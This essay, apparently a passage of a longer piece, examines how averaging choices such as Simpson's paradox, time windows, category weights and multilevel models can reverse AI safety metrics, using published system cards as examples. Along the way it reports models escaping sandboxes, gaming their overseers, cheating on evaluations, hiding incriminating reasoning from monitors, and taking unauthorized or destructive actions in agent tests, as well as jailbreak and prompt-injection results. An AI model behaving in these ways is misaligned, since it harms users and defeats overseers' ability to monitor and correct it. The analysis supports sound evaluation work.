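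Dirtiness is a collider, a common effect of two other factors. Pearl illustrates the mechanism with two independent coin tosses. If someone reports that at least one coin came up tails, learning that the first was heads proves that the second was tails.

A safety team could make this mistake by grouping replies by whether a human reviewed them. In the constructed example below, both models answer the same 1,000 prompts. Reviewers are more likely to see a reply if it is harmful, and also if it comes from the new model, which they watch more closely.

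| Harmful replies | Reviewed | Not reviewed | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 80 of 170 (47.1%) | 20 of 830 (2.4%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
| New model | 114 of 554 (20.6%) | 6 of 446 (1.3%) | 120 of 1,000 (12%) |

The new model is less safe overall, even though it looks safer in both groups. Reviewers put 440 of its harmless replies into the reviewed group, which lowered the share of harmful replies there. They also caught nearly all of its harmful replies, which left few in the other group. This is a case of Simpson's paradox in which the combined comparison is the correct one.

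Lindley and Novick advised analysts to consider only factors that exist before the treatment, such as sex, and to ignore those the treatment influences, such as height. That rule would exclude the reviews, but Pearl shows that a collider can also come before the treatment. Suppose people who love new features tend to join a company's test programme and later tend to choose the new model. People who work on dangerous subjects also tend to join, and they get more harmful replies from any model. Among members, someone who doesn't care about new features probably joined because of dangerous work. Members who choose the new model will therefore tend to have safer work, which makes the model look safer than it is, even though members joined before choosing a model.

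Group boundaries can also move. This probably happened with the SAT scores that fell in every band of school grades while rising overall. Sprenger and Weinberger attribute the pattern to grade inflation, which moved the best students in each band into the band above and lowered the average in both. An automatic risk label could affect a safety metric in the same way. In this constructed example, the label becomes more sensitive and moves 100 borderline conversations, eight of them with incidents, from low risk to high risk.

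| Conversations with incidents | High risk | Low risk | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old label | 20 of 100 (20%) | 18 of 900 (2%) | 38 of 1,000 (3.8%) |
| New label | 28 of 200 (14%) | 10 of 800 (1.25%) | 38 of 1,000 (3.8%) |

Both groups appear to improve, although every conversation is exactly the same.

Hernán and colleagues also separate confounding from non-collapsibility, where combining groups changes a measure even if both sides of the comparison have the same mix of subgroups. This happens with the odds ratio, a common measure in medicine, and Sprenger and Weinberger cite an example in which it is the same in every subgroup but half as large in the combined data. When the mixes are equal, non-collapsibility can change the size of an effect but not its direction, and differences in percentages avoid it.

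### Short and long windows

The effect of a release may depend on the time since it. On the first day, most of the new model's users come from the old model, so the mix has hardly changed. Suppose the adversarial share of prompts starts at 10% and rises by 2 percentage points a day, with the same number of prompts each day.

| Days in the window | Average adversarial share | New model's total | Compared with the old model's 4.8% |
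|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 2.9% | better |
| 7 | 16% | 4.0% | better |
| 11 | 20% | 4.8% | the same |
| 30 | 39% | 8.4% | worse |

The one-week average shows a temporary benefit, and the one-month average shows a lasting drawback. Both are correct, but a developer planning a one-week trial needs the short window, while one deciding whether to keep the model in service for a year needs a long one.

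The sign can also change over time when the mix is held constant. For patients with China's age distribution, early figures from March 2020 suggested that Italy's approach to Covid-19 led to fewer deaths per known case than China's. Von Kügelgen and colleagues found that this effect reversed in mid-March, around when health care reportedly collapsed in parts of Italy. The death rates covered all known cases up to each date, so the later figures came from longer windows. The collapse may well explain much of the change, but deaths also lag behind diagnoses, which makes early figures from a growing outbreak too low. Under either explanation, averaging alone would not have caused the reversal.

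Time periods can also be confounders. *Simpson's paradox in psychological science* describes two hypothetical researchers who apply for the same job. Over two years, journals accepted 60% of Mr A's papers and 40% of Ms B's. But Ms B had the higher rate in both 2010 (25% against 0%) and 2011 (100% against 75%). These rates imply that Mr A submitted 80% of his papers in 2011, the easier year, and Ms B only 20% of hers. If journals had simply become more lenient, the yearly figures would be fairer. If Mr A had held his papers back to improve them, the timing would be part of his skill, and the two-year figure would reflect it.

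### One headline figure or several

A developer choosing which model to release has to weigh gains against losses. A headline figure with weights fixed in advance makes that weighing explicit, and it is less noisy than the category scores it combines. If a change had no effect on any of 20 independent categories, testing each one at the 5% level would still flag at least one 64% of the time, and a developer or critic could cite whichever result suited their case.

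Philosophers have argued over whether such an average describes a real effect. Ellery Eells and Elliott Sober called the average effect a "sorry excuse for a causal concept", while John Dupré defended it. Sprenger and Weinberger side with Dupré, because a treatment that helps a population on average has a real effect on that population, even if it harms many of the subgroups. This seems right, but the average depends on the population's mix of subgroups. A hospital, a school and a software company will have different mixes, so a headline figure for one population may not hold for another.

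The case for separate figures is that an average can hide who is harmed. A model might give better answers to most users and worse ones to people in crisis. A single figure could give more weight to more serious harms, but people would have to agree on the weights, and there is no reason to expect a parent, a security researcher and a developer to do so.

Reporting separate figures also means deciding where to stop dividing the data. In a hypothetical example from Pearl, students who smoke get higher grades than those who don't overall, lower grades within each age group, and higher grades again within each combination of age and parental income. In principle, the sign could change with every new factor. The answer is to choose groups for causal reasons, as Arah (2008) also argues in *The role of causal reasoning in understanding Simpson's paradox*, rather than to divide the data until a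 preferred result appears.

How much a headline figure hides depends on why the signs differ. *De-paradox Tree* (2026), which presents a method for finding subgroups, distinguishes between reversals caused by an uneven mix of subgroups and those caused by subgroups with opposite signs. If only the mix is uneven, a standardized figure will have the same sign as every subgroup. If the subgroups have opposite signs, any single figure will be wrong about some of them, whatever the weights.

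In that case, it is better to report each group's figures separately. Readers who have the rate and the number of prompts for each group can calculate a headline figure with any weights they prefer, but they can't recover the group rates from the headline figure alone.

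## What do published safety reports reveal about their averaging?

Developers publish enough detail about some safety metrics for a reader to recompute the average with different weights, but for others they publish only the average. Both kinds often appear in the same system card, the safety document for a new model.

### Two figures from one card

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a simulation of Astra, the flagship model released on 3 September, at work inside the company. OpenAI took 54,218 past tasks from its coding agent, Codex, removed the final turn of each conversation, and had both Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, write a new one. An automated monitor graded the new turns for misaligned behaviour, such as deleting data without asking, on a scale from 0 to 4. Astra received 34 flags at severity 3 or above, and Sol received 73.

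These counts are enough to check OpenAI's claim of 53% fewer flags. Each task counts once, and both models had the same tasks. The 95% interval, calculated as if the two sets of results were independent, runs from about 30% to 69% fewer flags, so chance is a very unlikely explanation. When OpenAI repeated the comparison without the tasks in which either model's reasoning mentioned being tested, the reduction was 57%.

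The 53% improvement from Sol to Astra is well documented, but it may be overstated. The monitor judged the models by their chain of thought, the reasoning they write out before answering, and OpenAI reports that Astra is less likely than Sol to put incriminating information there. The two models would be equally safe if the monitor had been only 47% as likely to catch Astra's severe actions as Sol's. That would be a big difference in detection, so Astra probably did behave better. The direction of change also varied by type of behaviour, with flags for deception and for leaking data becoming less common and flags for searching for credentials becoming more common.

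The results for simulated office work are much harder to check. OpenAI placed its models in realistic email, browsing and sales software and recorded how often they caused harm that nobody had asked for. It tested each model with and without a confirmation policy, which tells the model when to ask the user for approval. The last row below is calculated from the published rates.

| Share of misaligned outcomes | GPT-5.6 Luna, no policy | GPT-5.6 Sol, no policy | Astra, no policy | Astra, with policy |
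|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorized transactions | 33.5% | 38.0% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Sending out private data | 15.4% | 14.1% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| Destructive action | 2.4% | 2.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Service disruption | 0.6% | 0.8% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| Weakening security | 7.3% | 8.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Unauthorized messages to outsiders | 15.6% | 12.9% | 1.7% | 1.4% |
| Circumventing restrictions | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
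| Overall, as published | 19.7% | 18.8% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Overall, with equal weights | 10.7% | 11.0% | 1.8% | 1.5% |

The overall rate in OpenAI's table isn't a simple average of the seven categories. It also can't be the share of tasks in a common set that had any bad outcome, because Sol's overall rate is lower than its rate for transactions alone. The categories presumably have different numbers of tasks, but the table has no counts, weights or intervals, so a reader can't tell how much those numbers differ.

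Changing the category weights reverses at least one comparison. Luna, the cheapest model in the GPT-5.6 family, is worse than Sol overall in the published figures but slightly better with equal weights. The order can reverse because the differences have mixed signs, with Luna better in four categories, worse in two and the same in one. Judging which order is more useful would require knowing what the tasks were and how many fell into each category.

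OpenAI concludes that the confirmation policy reduced Astra's rate further. The overall rate fell by 0.4 points, but the rates in two of the seven categories rose. If the two overall rates came from separate samples, each sample would need about 15,000 tasks for a 0.4-point gap to reach two standard errors. The 0.3% rate for service disruption could be a single failure in 300 or 400 runs. The policy's benefit is much clearer for Sol, whose overall rate fell from 18.8% to 8.0%.

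### An adjustment that readers can undo

OpenAI publishes a length adjustment that reverses the order of its models on HealthBench, a test of how well and how safely models answer health questions. Longer answers tend to score higher because they have more chances to satisfy the grading criteria, so OpenAI subtracts 2.99 points for every 500 characters above 2,000 and adds points at the same rate for shorter answers.

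| HealthBench | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score before adjustment | 58.4 | 55.6 | 56.9 |
| Average length in characters | 2,313 | 1,764 | 1,760 |
| Score after adjustment | 56.5 | 57.0 | 58.3 |

GPT-5.5 ranks first before the length adjustment and last after it. The penalty is linear in answer length, so adjusting the average gives the same result as averaging the adjusted answers, and the three rows are enough to reproduce the calculation. Astra overtakes GPT-5.5 with any penalty above about 1.36 points per 500 characters. A reader who thinks long answers deserve their extra points can reject the adjustment and see what changes.

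On 22 September, OpenAI replaced the original Astra scores because of a misconfigured test and recorded the change in a log at the top of the card.

### Means and worst cases

OpenAI uses several kinds of average for resistance to attack. Its internal test of prompt injection, in which malicious instructions hidden in a web page or file are meant to take over an agent, averages over individual queries. Resistance rose from 96.23% for Sol to 99.79% for Astra, so failures became about 18 times rarer. Gray Swan's test counts an attack as successful if any of 15 attempts works, then averages over the behaviours the attacks were meant to cause. The attack success rate fell from 27.0% to 8.5%, about a threefold reduction. The tests used different attacks, so the averaging method explains only part of the difference between the two reductions, and perhaps not much of it.

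For jailbreaks that unfold over a conversation, OpenAI reports a worst-case "all-of-k" figure, which counts a model as safe only if all k jailbreak attempts fail. It shows this figure for a range of values of k, so readers can see whether the ranking of two models changes as k grows. For a fixed set of jailbreak prompts, it reports the share that the model refused, with 95% intervals.

OpenAI's definition of its score for simulated conversations about mental health is unclear. OpenAI says it checks whether any of the model's replies in a conversation violates policy, but it describes the published score as the share of messages that don't. If 1% of messages violated policy, independently of one another, 18% of 20-message conversations would contain at least one violation. The same behaviour would then score 99% if OpenAI counts messages and 82% if it counts conversations.

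Some figures apply to only one setting. OpenAI gives several alignment results at maximum reasoning effort, where the model thinks for as long as it can. In one test, Sol tried to get around a warning in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. Users who choose less effort could see different rates. In its card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI said it would show a curve across effort levels instead of a single score, which is the better practice.

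The British government's AI Security Institute supplied counts for two versions of another test on Astra, in which the model faced difficult cybersecurity challenges in a simulation. The model attacked outside software projects in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled it out. The counts were published separately, so readers don't have to rely on a pooled rate of 6.2%, which would describe neither condition.

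### Which version of the model?

Outside testers often get a model before its developer has finished it. For three days, Apollo Research tested a version of Astra that OpenAI calls near-final and representative. Anthropic gave METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, an early version of the model that became Claude Mythos 5.2. Mowshowitz quotes a statement in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that the early version "was stronger on AI R&D capabilities than the released model". Results for the early version might therefore overstate what the released model can do, and the two versions may also differ in safety behaviour.

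Developers also change models late, or after release. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol in November 2026 with the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026). According to passages quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI found that the models resisted jailbreaks less well than before and then adjusted when they refuse high-risk requests. A jailbreak score from before the adjustment would describe a model that no customer received. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page also lists October updates to GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, about a month after the company added those models to the Astra card.

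When OpenAI reruns older models for comparison, it uses their latest versions, so the scores may not match the models as they were at launch. OpenAI also changes its evaluation categories. For GPT-5.6, it renamed violence as gore, which doesn't affect comparisons because the test stayed the same. It also merged harassment and hate into one evaluation because they overlapped, so nobody can continue the old series for hate without separate results for the two old categories.

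The Astra card also has a figure that follows a metric through training. It shows oversight gaming, where a model acts on its reasoning about how it will be graded in a way that undermines the test. OpenAI measures this only among runs that its grader judged to be aligned, and warns that the share of such runs also changes during training. The following constructed numbers show why the warning matters:

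| | All runs | Runs judged aligned | Of those, oversight gaming | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early checkpoint | 1,000 | 500 | 50 | 10% |
| Late checkpoint | 1,000 | 900 | 72 | 8% |

The published rate would fall although the model games its overseers more often. Dividing by all runs would give 5% and then 7.2%.

### Anthropic and Google

An approximate denominator is available for Anthropic's tests of whether AI agents escape a sandbox, a closed environment meant to contain them. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Anthropic ran more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox. Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of them, compared with 3.3% for Opus 5.5, 5.1% for Sonnet 5.5, 21% for Mythos 5.1 and 39% for Mythos 5.

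With about 1,800 scenarios per model, the standard error of the gap between Mythos 5.2 and Opus 5.5 is roughly 0.6 points, so the order of those two could be due to sampling error. The fall from 21% to 3.1% between versions of Mythos is too large for that. Most of the scenarios could only be solved by escaping, so these percentages don't estimate how often a model would escape in ordinary use. Mythos 5.2 also said more often than other recent Claude models that it suspected it was being tested, which Anthropic says makes its real behaviour harder to predict.

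Other Anthropic results come from very small samples, but Anthropic reports the counts. In a test of help with biology, 13 of 16 participants (81%) said that they could not have finished the task in 16 hours without Mythos 5.2. The 95% interval runs from about 57% to 93%, so a reader who saw only the percentage could mistake it for a precise result.

The executive summary of Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5.5 (2026) describes in words which safety results improved and which got worse. In conversations of several turns, the model improved on biological weapons but got worse on surveillance and influence operations compared with Opus 5. Its rate of harmless replies to single requests was slightly lower, mainly because of requests about illegal substances. As a coding and computer-use agent, it helped with legitimate and dual-use security work more often than any other model tested,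 but it also refused malicious requests least often. Averaging those last two rates could hide both changes. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (2026) also sums up the safety results in words, calling them "mixed" compared with Mythos 5, which is more useful than reporting an average close to zero.

Readers can't reanalyse one of the results in Google's documents for Gemini 4 Argon. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, Mowshowitz quotes the 14-page model card as saying that the results of red-teaming (attempts by testers to provoke harmful behaviour) "satisfied required launch thresholds". That statement doesn't include the rate, the number of attempts or the distance from the threshold. The separate safety report is 217 pages long, but Mowshowitz complains that he often couldn't tell what its scores meant.

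He also accuses Google of comparing Argon with Gemini 3.8 Flash on some measures and with Gemini 3.1 Pro on others so that Argon always wins, which he says is clearest on sycophancy. If Argon's score lies between those of the two older models, whether it counts as an improvement depends on which one it is compared with. Google could settle the matter by adding a column so that both older models appear on every measure.

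### Figures for a period

Periodic reports are usually even less detailed than system cards. 新智元's *离谱，Claude半年封杀1140万账号！申诉后仅4.2万翻案* (2026), a Chinese news report, cites the half-yearly figures that Anthropic published in July. From January to June 2026, the company banned 11.4 million accounts and received 398,000 appeals, of which 42,000 succeeded.

| Share | Result |
|---|---|
| Bans that led to an appeal | 3.5% |
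| Appeals that succeeded | 10.6% |
| Bans overturned on appeal | 0.37% |

The totals don't support 新智元's claim that the low success rate proves appeals are nearly pointless and that Anthropic would rather ban many innocent users than miss a guilty one. Most people who run thousands of fake accounts won't appeal, and neither will some innocent users, so the share of mistaken bans could be close to 0.37% or well above it.

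The ban total is a count with no denominator, such as the number of active accounts, so it doesn't measure the rate of misuse. It would rise if Anthropic gained users or improved its detection, even if each user behaved as before. The total also doesn't show how bans changed from month to month. It would be the same whether bans stayed at 1.9 million a month or rose steadily from 0.9 million in January to 2.9 million in June.

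Anthropic's reports on misuse cover irregular windows. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. Earlier reports appeared in March, August and November 2025, so the gaps between publications were five, three and ten months. A rise in the number of cases from one report to the next could reflect only a longer gap. Anthropic also warns that it chose the most notable and novel cases rather than typical ones, so they are not a sound basis for a trend.

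Some figures are published without a stated time period. Help Net Security reports that Anthropic recorded about 55% fewer blocked requests in early testing of Claude Fable 5.2, the version of Mythos 5.2 with stricter safeguards, than with Fable 5.1. Blocks fell by about 60% for cybersecurity and 40% for biology. If those were the only two categories, cybersecurity must have made up about three quarters of the earlier blocks, since 0.75 × 60% + 0.25 × 40% = 55%. If biology had made up three quarters instead, the same changes would have produced an overall fall of 45%. A fall in blocks could mean fewer false alarms or more missed attacks. Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before, but readers can't verify that from the number of blocks.

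OpenAI also gave no time period for its figures on the share of messages involving users in distress. It gave more detail about the simulated ChatGPT traffic in its GPT-5.6 card, for which it sampled conversations uniformly after excluding those with images or audio and those of users who don't share their data. Besides the rise in sexual content, OpenAI forecast that disallowed replies about mental health would fall by roughly 40%, from 0.03% to 0.02%, and that the average rate of violations would be about the same as for GPT-5.5. It also compared a simulation of GPT-5.5 with that model's actual traffic and found a typical error of a factor of 1.2. That is smaller than the forecast change for either sexual content or mental health, though OpenAI found larger errors in rarer categories.

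### The start of a trend

The choice of starting year has a large effect on one of the most cited trends in AI. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes 50% of the time. Task length is the time a skilled person would need. *Time Horizon 1.1*, published in January 2026, gives three doubling times, depending on where the fitted line begins. The growth per year is calculated from these doubling times.

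| First year included | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196.5 days | 3.6-fold |
| 2023 | 130.8 days | 6.9-fold |
| 2024 | 88.6 days | 17-fold |

Starting later makes yearly growth look nearly five times as fast, but growth is positive for every start date. The time horizon has risen faster in recent years and has never had a long decline, so dropping the early years can make the trend steeper but can't reverse it. The time horizon also measures ability, and a longer one may make a model more dangerous or more useful. A forecaster who quotes only one doubling time should say which years it covers, because two-year forecasts based on the fastest and slowest of these rates differ by a factor of more than 20.

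### The same name for different metrics

Some of the confusion comes from how benchmarks define their metrics. *AISafetyBenchExplorer* (Solanke, April 2026) catalogued the metric definitions of 195 safety benchmarks released since 2018 and found that familiar names often covered different measurements. A refusal rate may count refusals of harmful requests, where higher is better, or of harmless ones, where lower is better. A "safety score" can mean that a model leaked no forbidden information or be a weighted average of medical risks.

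The definition of attack success rate can reverse a comparison between two models. Some benchmarks count every successful jailbreak, while others count each strategy once. If one strategy jailbreaks model A 30 times, and 10 different strategies each jailbreak model B once, then A looks worse by the raw count and B looks worse by the number of strategies.

Solanke found at least five ways of combining results into a headline score. Some benchmarks weight all parts equally, and others weight them by subject or by difficulty. Some give no credit for a result if the model cheated. Others use a lexicographic order, which ranks models by the most important criterion and uses the rest only to break ties. Under that rule, a model that scores 95 on the most important criterion and 60 on the next ranks above one that scores 94 and 90, although the second model's average is 14.5 points higher.

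Separate averages can also hide how often two properties occur together. NESSiE, one of the benchmarks in the catalogue, checks whether a model both withholds forbidden information and provides permitted information in paired cases. If a model does each in 60% of pairs, it may do both in anywhere from 20% to 60% of them. Duncan and Davis found the same kind of limits for totals. Only the results for individual pairs can narrow the range.

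Solanke writes that 36% of the benchmarks in the catalogue have appeared only as preprints, papers that haven't passed peer review. But the catalogue lists 46 preprints, which is 24% of its 195 benchmarks. The 36% presumably uses a smaller denominator, the benchmarks whose place of publication is known, which would number about 128.

Solanke recommends that every benchmark come with a register of its metrics, including who or what judges the answers and how the results are combined. Solanke also classes the code repositories of 137 of the 195 benchmarks as stale, and old code makes it harder to rerun a test on a new model. Solanke argues for the register using examples, without counting how often benchmarks share a name but differ in method, and acknowledges that such a count would strengthen the argument.

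### What the rules require

Legislators have focused on what developers must report and when. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a report that includes a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments when they release a new frontier model. They must also send the state a summary of the risks from internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, resembles SB 53 but gives developers less time to report a safety incident.

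Developers can sign the European Union's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories send the EU's AI Office a report on each of their riskiest models, and generally update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months. Each report has to include random samples of inputs and outputs from the evaluations. The samples help officials see what a test involved, but there are too few to recompute an average.

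None of these three sets of rules requires a particular averaging method. One developer could report the mean over all attempts and another the worst result of 15, and both could comply. Requiring everyone to use the same formula would probably be a mistake, since a regulator counting total harm and a developer comparing two models need different averages. Requiring developers to report the count, the window and the weights beside each figure would be more useful.

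The US National Institute of Standards and Technology has dealt with the statistics more directly, though its guidance isn't binding. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026) separates a model's accuracy on the questions in a test from its accuracy on the wider set of questions the test represents. This difference matters for a result reported in UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*. On Gray Swan's tracker, GPT-6.2 Astra cheated at a rate of 0.8% over 25 scenarios. If each scenario had been run once, a single case of cheating would give a rate of 4%, so Gray Swan must have run the scenarios several times each. More runs would make the 0.8% more precise for those 25 scenarios, but they would reveal little about how often the model cheats in other scenarios.

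### The case for item-level results

In 2023, Ryan Burnell and colleagues argued in *Rethink reporting of evaluation results in AI* that averages hide where a system fails. They asked researchers to break results down by the features of the task and to publish the outcome for every test item. HELM, a large benchmarking project at Stanford University, lets readers see individual prompts and answers, and METR publishes the results of individual runs behind its time horizons. System cards have moved partly in this direction by reporting more categories, intervals and counts, but the office-work results for Astra show that progress is uneven.

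Developers have good reasons for keeping test items private. Once a test is public, its questions can end up in the training data of later models, which then score well without being safer. A list of jailbreaks that worked would help attackers, particularly in biology and cybersecurity. OpenAI also builds some of its tests from real conversations, which may contain personal details.

These reasons apply much more to the text of the prompts than to the results. A developer could publish a file containing only an item number, a category, and whether each model passed, without revealing any prompts. Readers could then recompute the office-work averages with any weights, count the tasks in each category, and test whether the 0.4-point improvement was due to chance. Very small categories might still identify a person or an unusual attack, but the developer could merge those before publishing.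 If even that is too risky, an outside auditor could receive the full file and publish the recalculated figures.

A harder objection to answer is that critics could search such a file for the grouping that makes a model look worst. But developers can already search privately for the grouping that makes it look best, and readers can't check the result without the file.

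## How can one test whether a sign depends on the averaging?

Anyone who has the individual results behind a safety metric can recompute its trend with other windows and groups and see whether the sign changes. It is harder to judge whether a change means anything, because long windows leave few data points and an analyst who tries enough windows will probably find both signs by chance.

One test case is the constructed training run from the discussion of time windows, in which a sustained increase in safety data raised the refusal score but a one-step surge lowered it. Suppose the run lasts 120 steps and its slow part stays at each level for 12 steps.

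### Decisions to make before looking

The analyst should first write down the question, because "Does the refusal score rise when this run gets more safety data?" and "Do models with more safety data refuse more?" can have opposite answers. The analyst should then choose the unit of observation and the main averaging window. The window should suit the decision that depends on it, so a developer who adjusts the training data every 12 steps needs 12-step averages.

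The analyst should also fix the range of other windows to try. If a model refuses 90% of harmful prompts and each step has 50 prompts, a single step's refusal rate has a standard error of about 4 percentage points and may be too noisy to use alone. A run should probably have at least ten windows, so in a run of 120 steps each window can be at most 12 steps long.

A window of m steps can start in m different places, so lengths from 1 to 12 give 1 + 2 + … + 12 = 78 slopes. The analyst should plot all of them against window length, with their uncertainty intervals. If one starting point in twelve disagrees with the rest, the likely causes are noise or a training schedule that repeats once per window.

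### How many points are left

A straight line has two unknowns, its height and its slope, so fitting it to n points leaves n − 2 degrees of freedom for estimating the noise. With fewer degrees of freedom, a slope must lie more standard errors from zero to be significant at the usual 5% level. That number of standard errors is the critical t value. For 120 measurements:

| Steps per window | Windows | Degrees of freedom | Critical t | Smallest significant correlation |
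|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 120 | 118 | 1.98 | 0.18 |
| 5 | 24 | 22 | 2.07 | 0.40 |
| 12 | 10 | 8 | 2.31 | 0.63 |
| 20 | 6 | 4 | 2.78 | 0.81 |
| 30 | 4 | 2 | 4.30 | 0.95 |
| 40 | 3 | 1 | 12.71 | 0.997 |

With 30-step windows, even a correlation of 0.94 could be chance.

Rolling windows, which move forward one step at a time, do not avoid the problem. The run contains 91 overlapping windows of 30 steps, but neighbouring windows share 29 of their 30 steps, so the 91 averages hold little more information than four separate windows. A standard regression program would still treat the 91 averages as independent and use a critical value of 1.99.

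Autocorrelation, the tendency of neighbouring values to resemble each other, causes the same error without any averaging. If two unrelated series both have a correlation of 0.8 between neighbouring steps, 120 steps give about as much information about their relation as 26 independent steps. In the constructed run, the usual formula gives the single-step slope a standard error of 0.08. Because the slow part repeats itself for 12 steps at a time, the true standard error is about 0.18 if both parts are normally distributed.

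### Two slopes with opposite signs

Opposite signs alone are very little evidence that the sign depends on the averaging. For example, slopes of −0.2 and +0.4, with standard errors of 0.2 and 0.4, differ by 0.6. If the estimates are independent, that difference has a standard error of about 0.45, so both could easily be estimates of the same slope.

Suppose the constructed run happens to give its expected slopes:

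| | Estimate | Standard error | Estimate divided by standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single steps | −0.5 | 0.18 | −2.8 |
| 12-step averages | +0.6 | 0.28 | +2.1 |
| Difference | 1.1 | 0.26 | +4.2 |

The difference between the slopes is clearly significant, so the choice of window affects the slope. But a reversal requires both slopes to differ from zero in opposite directions, and the t-statistic for the 12-step slope is below its critical value of 2.31, so the true slope at that window could be zero. Two more windows, for a total of 144 steps, would have made the 12-step slope significant if the estimate had stayed at +0.6.

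The standard error of the difference is 0.26 instead of 0.33 because the two slopes come from the same data and tend to err in the same direction. An analyst can get it without any theory by a block jackknife, which deletes one block of 12 steps, recomputes both slopes and subtracts them, then does the same for each of the other blocks. If d(k) is the difference without block k, and D is the average of the ten differences, then

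standard error = √(9/10 × the sum of (d(k) − D)²)

*Measuring the Arrow of Time* (Bhandari, 2026) uses this method on a different problem, finding which of several time series moves first. In the paper's simulations, the 95% intervals contained the true value 93.7% of the time.

A developer with several training runs can more simply calculate the difference between the slopes once per run and apply an ordinary t test to those differences. With five runs, the test has four degrees of freedom and a critical value of 2.78. The test allows any dependence between steps within a run, provided the runs are independent.

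### Allowing for the search

The critical values above apply to windows chosen in advance. Someone who picks the most positive and most negative of 78 slopes needs a stricter test.

One test is to rotate the record of safety data by at least 30 steps, moving the end of the run to the beginning, so that each step's data is paired with another step's refusal score. Rotation preserves the autocorrelation of each series but breaks the link between them. The analyst recomputes all 78 slopes, divides each by its standard error, and keeps the highest and lowest results. Repeating this for many rotations shows how extreme the search's results can be when the two series are unrelated. The real record supports a reversal only if its highest result is unusually high and its lowest unusually low compared with those from the rotations.

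Bhandari uses rotations to test whether one series helps predict another. To correct for testing several time scales, Bhandari applies the same random rearrangements to all of them. The test for windows combines the two ideas. Two of Bhandari's warnings also carry over:

- Rearrange the raw steps and then average them. Rearranging the averages leaves any pattern that the averaging created out of the comparison.
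- If the analysis controls for other factors, remove their influence from both series before rotating. In Bhandari's data on financial markets, skipping this step gave a p-value about a third of the correct 0.0175.

A short run allows few rotations. With 120 steps, only 61 rotations shift one series by at least 30 steps in either direction, so the p-value cannot go below 1/62, or 1.6%. Rotation also misleads if either series has a trend, as refusal scores often do during training, because it joins the end of the series to its start. The analyst can subtract the trend, but that also removes the slowest-changing part of the relation, which may be the part being tested. Several independent runs give a much better test.

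One can also run the whole procedure on simulated data whose slope is the same at every window, where it should find a reversal in no more than about 5% of cases. Bhandari ran a similar check on the market analysis, with realistic swings in volatility, and got false alarms in 0 to 6% of 100 simulations.

### Fitting both group slopes at once

For groups, the analyst can estimate the within-group and between-group slopes in one equation. For models in families, let X be a model's amount of safety training, F its family's average and Y its number of harmful replies:

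Y = a + b(within) × (X − F) + b(between) × F + u + v × (X − F) + e

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| a | Predicted harmful replies for a family with no safety training |
| b(within) | Change in harmful replies per unit of training, among models of the same family |
| b(between) | Change per unit of average training, from one family to another |
| u | How far this family lies above or below the line through the family averages |
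| v | How far this family's own slope differs from b(within) |
| e | What remains for the individual model |

The nine constructed models fit this equation exactly when a = 1, b(within) = −1, b(between) = +1 and the last three terms are zero. For the small model in family A, X is 1 and F is 2, so Y = 1 + (−1) × (−1) + 1 × 2 = 4.

As with windows, the analyst tests the difference between the two slopes and then each slope against zero. The between-group slope is usually harder to test, because each family contributes only one point, however many models it contains. Three families leave one degree of freedom and a critical t value of 12.71. With ten families, the critical value falls to 2.31.

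This model is multilevel because it assumes that u and v come from bell curves and estimates how widely each varies. For a given average slope, the spread of v determines what share of families have a slope of the opposite sign. If the average slope is −1, about 2% of families have a positive slope when the standard deviation of the family slopes is 0.5, and about 16% do when it is 1.

A common shortcut keeps u but uses a single slope for X. That slope blends the within-group and between-group slopes, so the shortcut can hide a reversal.

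A single reply is either harmful or not, so Y becomes the log-odds of harm, log(p / (1 − p)), where p is the chance of a harmful reply. Recent AI evaluations use such models mainly because their test items come in clusters. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (2026) gives each question template its own u when re-examining a mathematics test, because questions made from the same template are not independent. If 100 templates have 50 versions each, and a fifth of the variance in results lies between templates, the 5,000 answers carry about as much information as 460 independent ones.

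*Beyond State-of-the-Art* (2026) compares language models on yes/no questions about 200 research papers, using a statistical model with separate terms for the language model, question and paper. It then applies Dunnett's test, which adjusts for comparing many models with one baseline. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of AI and human peer review, first averages results by paper and then checks them with a multilevel model of the individual items. The same check makes sense for safety metrics.

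*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), a trial of whether AI helps novices with laboratory biology, modelled its five tasks both separately and with partial pooling. Partial pooling moves each group's estimate towards the average of all groups, and moves noisy estimates furthest. This reduces the risk of mistaking a negative estimate caused by noise for a real effect, which would have helped with Kadadekar's correlations from about eight versions per model.

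Partial pooling can itself change a sign. Suppose the average effect is +5 points, true effects vary between tasks with a standard deviation of 3, and one task has an estimate of −4 with a standard error of 6. The estimate gets a weight of 3² / (3² + 6²) = 0.2, so the pooled figure is 0.2 × (−4) + 0.8 × 5 = +3.2. If the standard error were 1, the pooled figure would be −3.1. A report should therefore give the separate estimates alongside the pooled ones.

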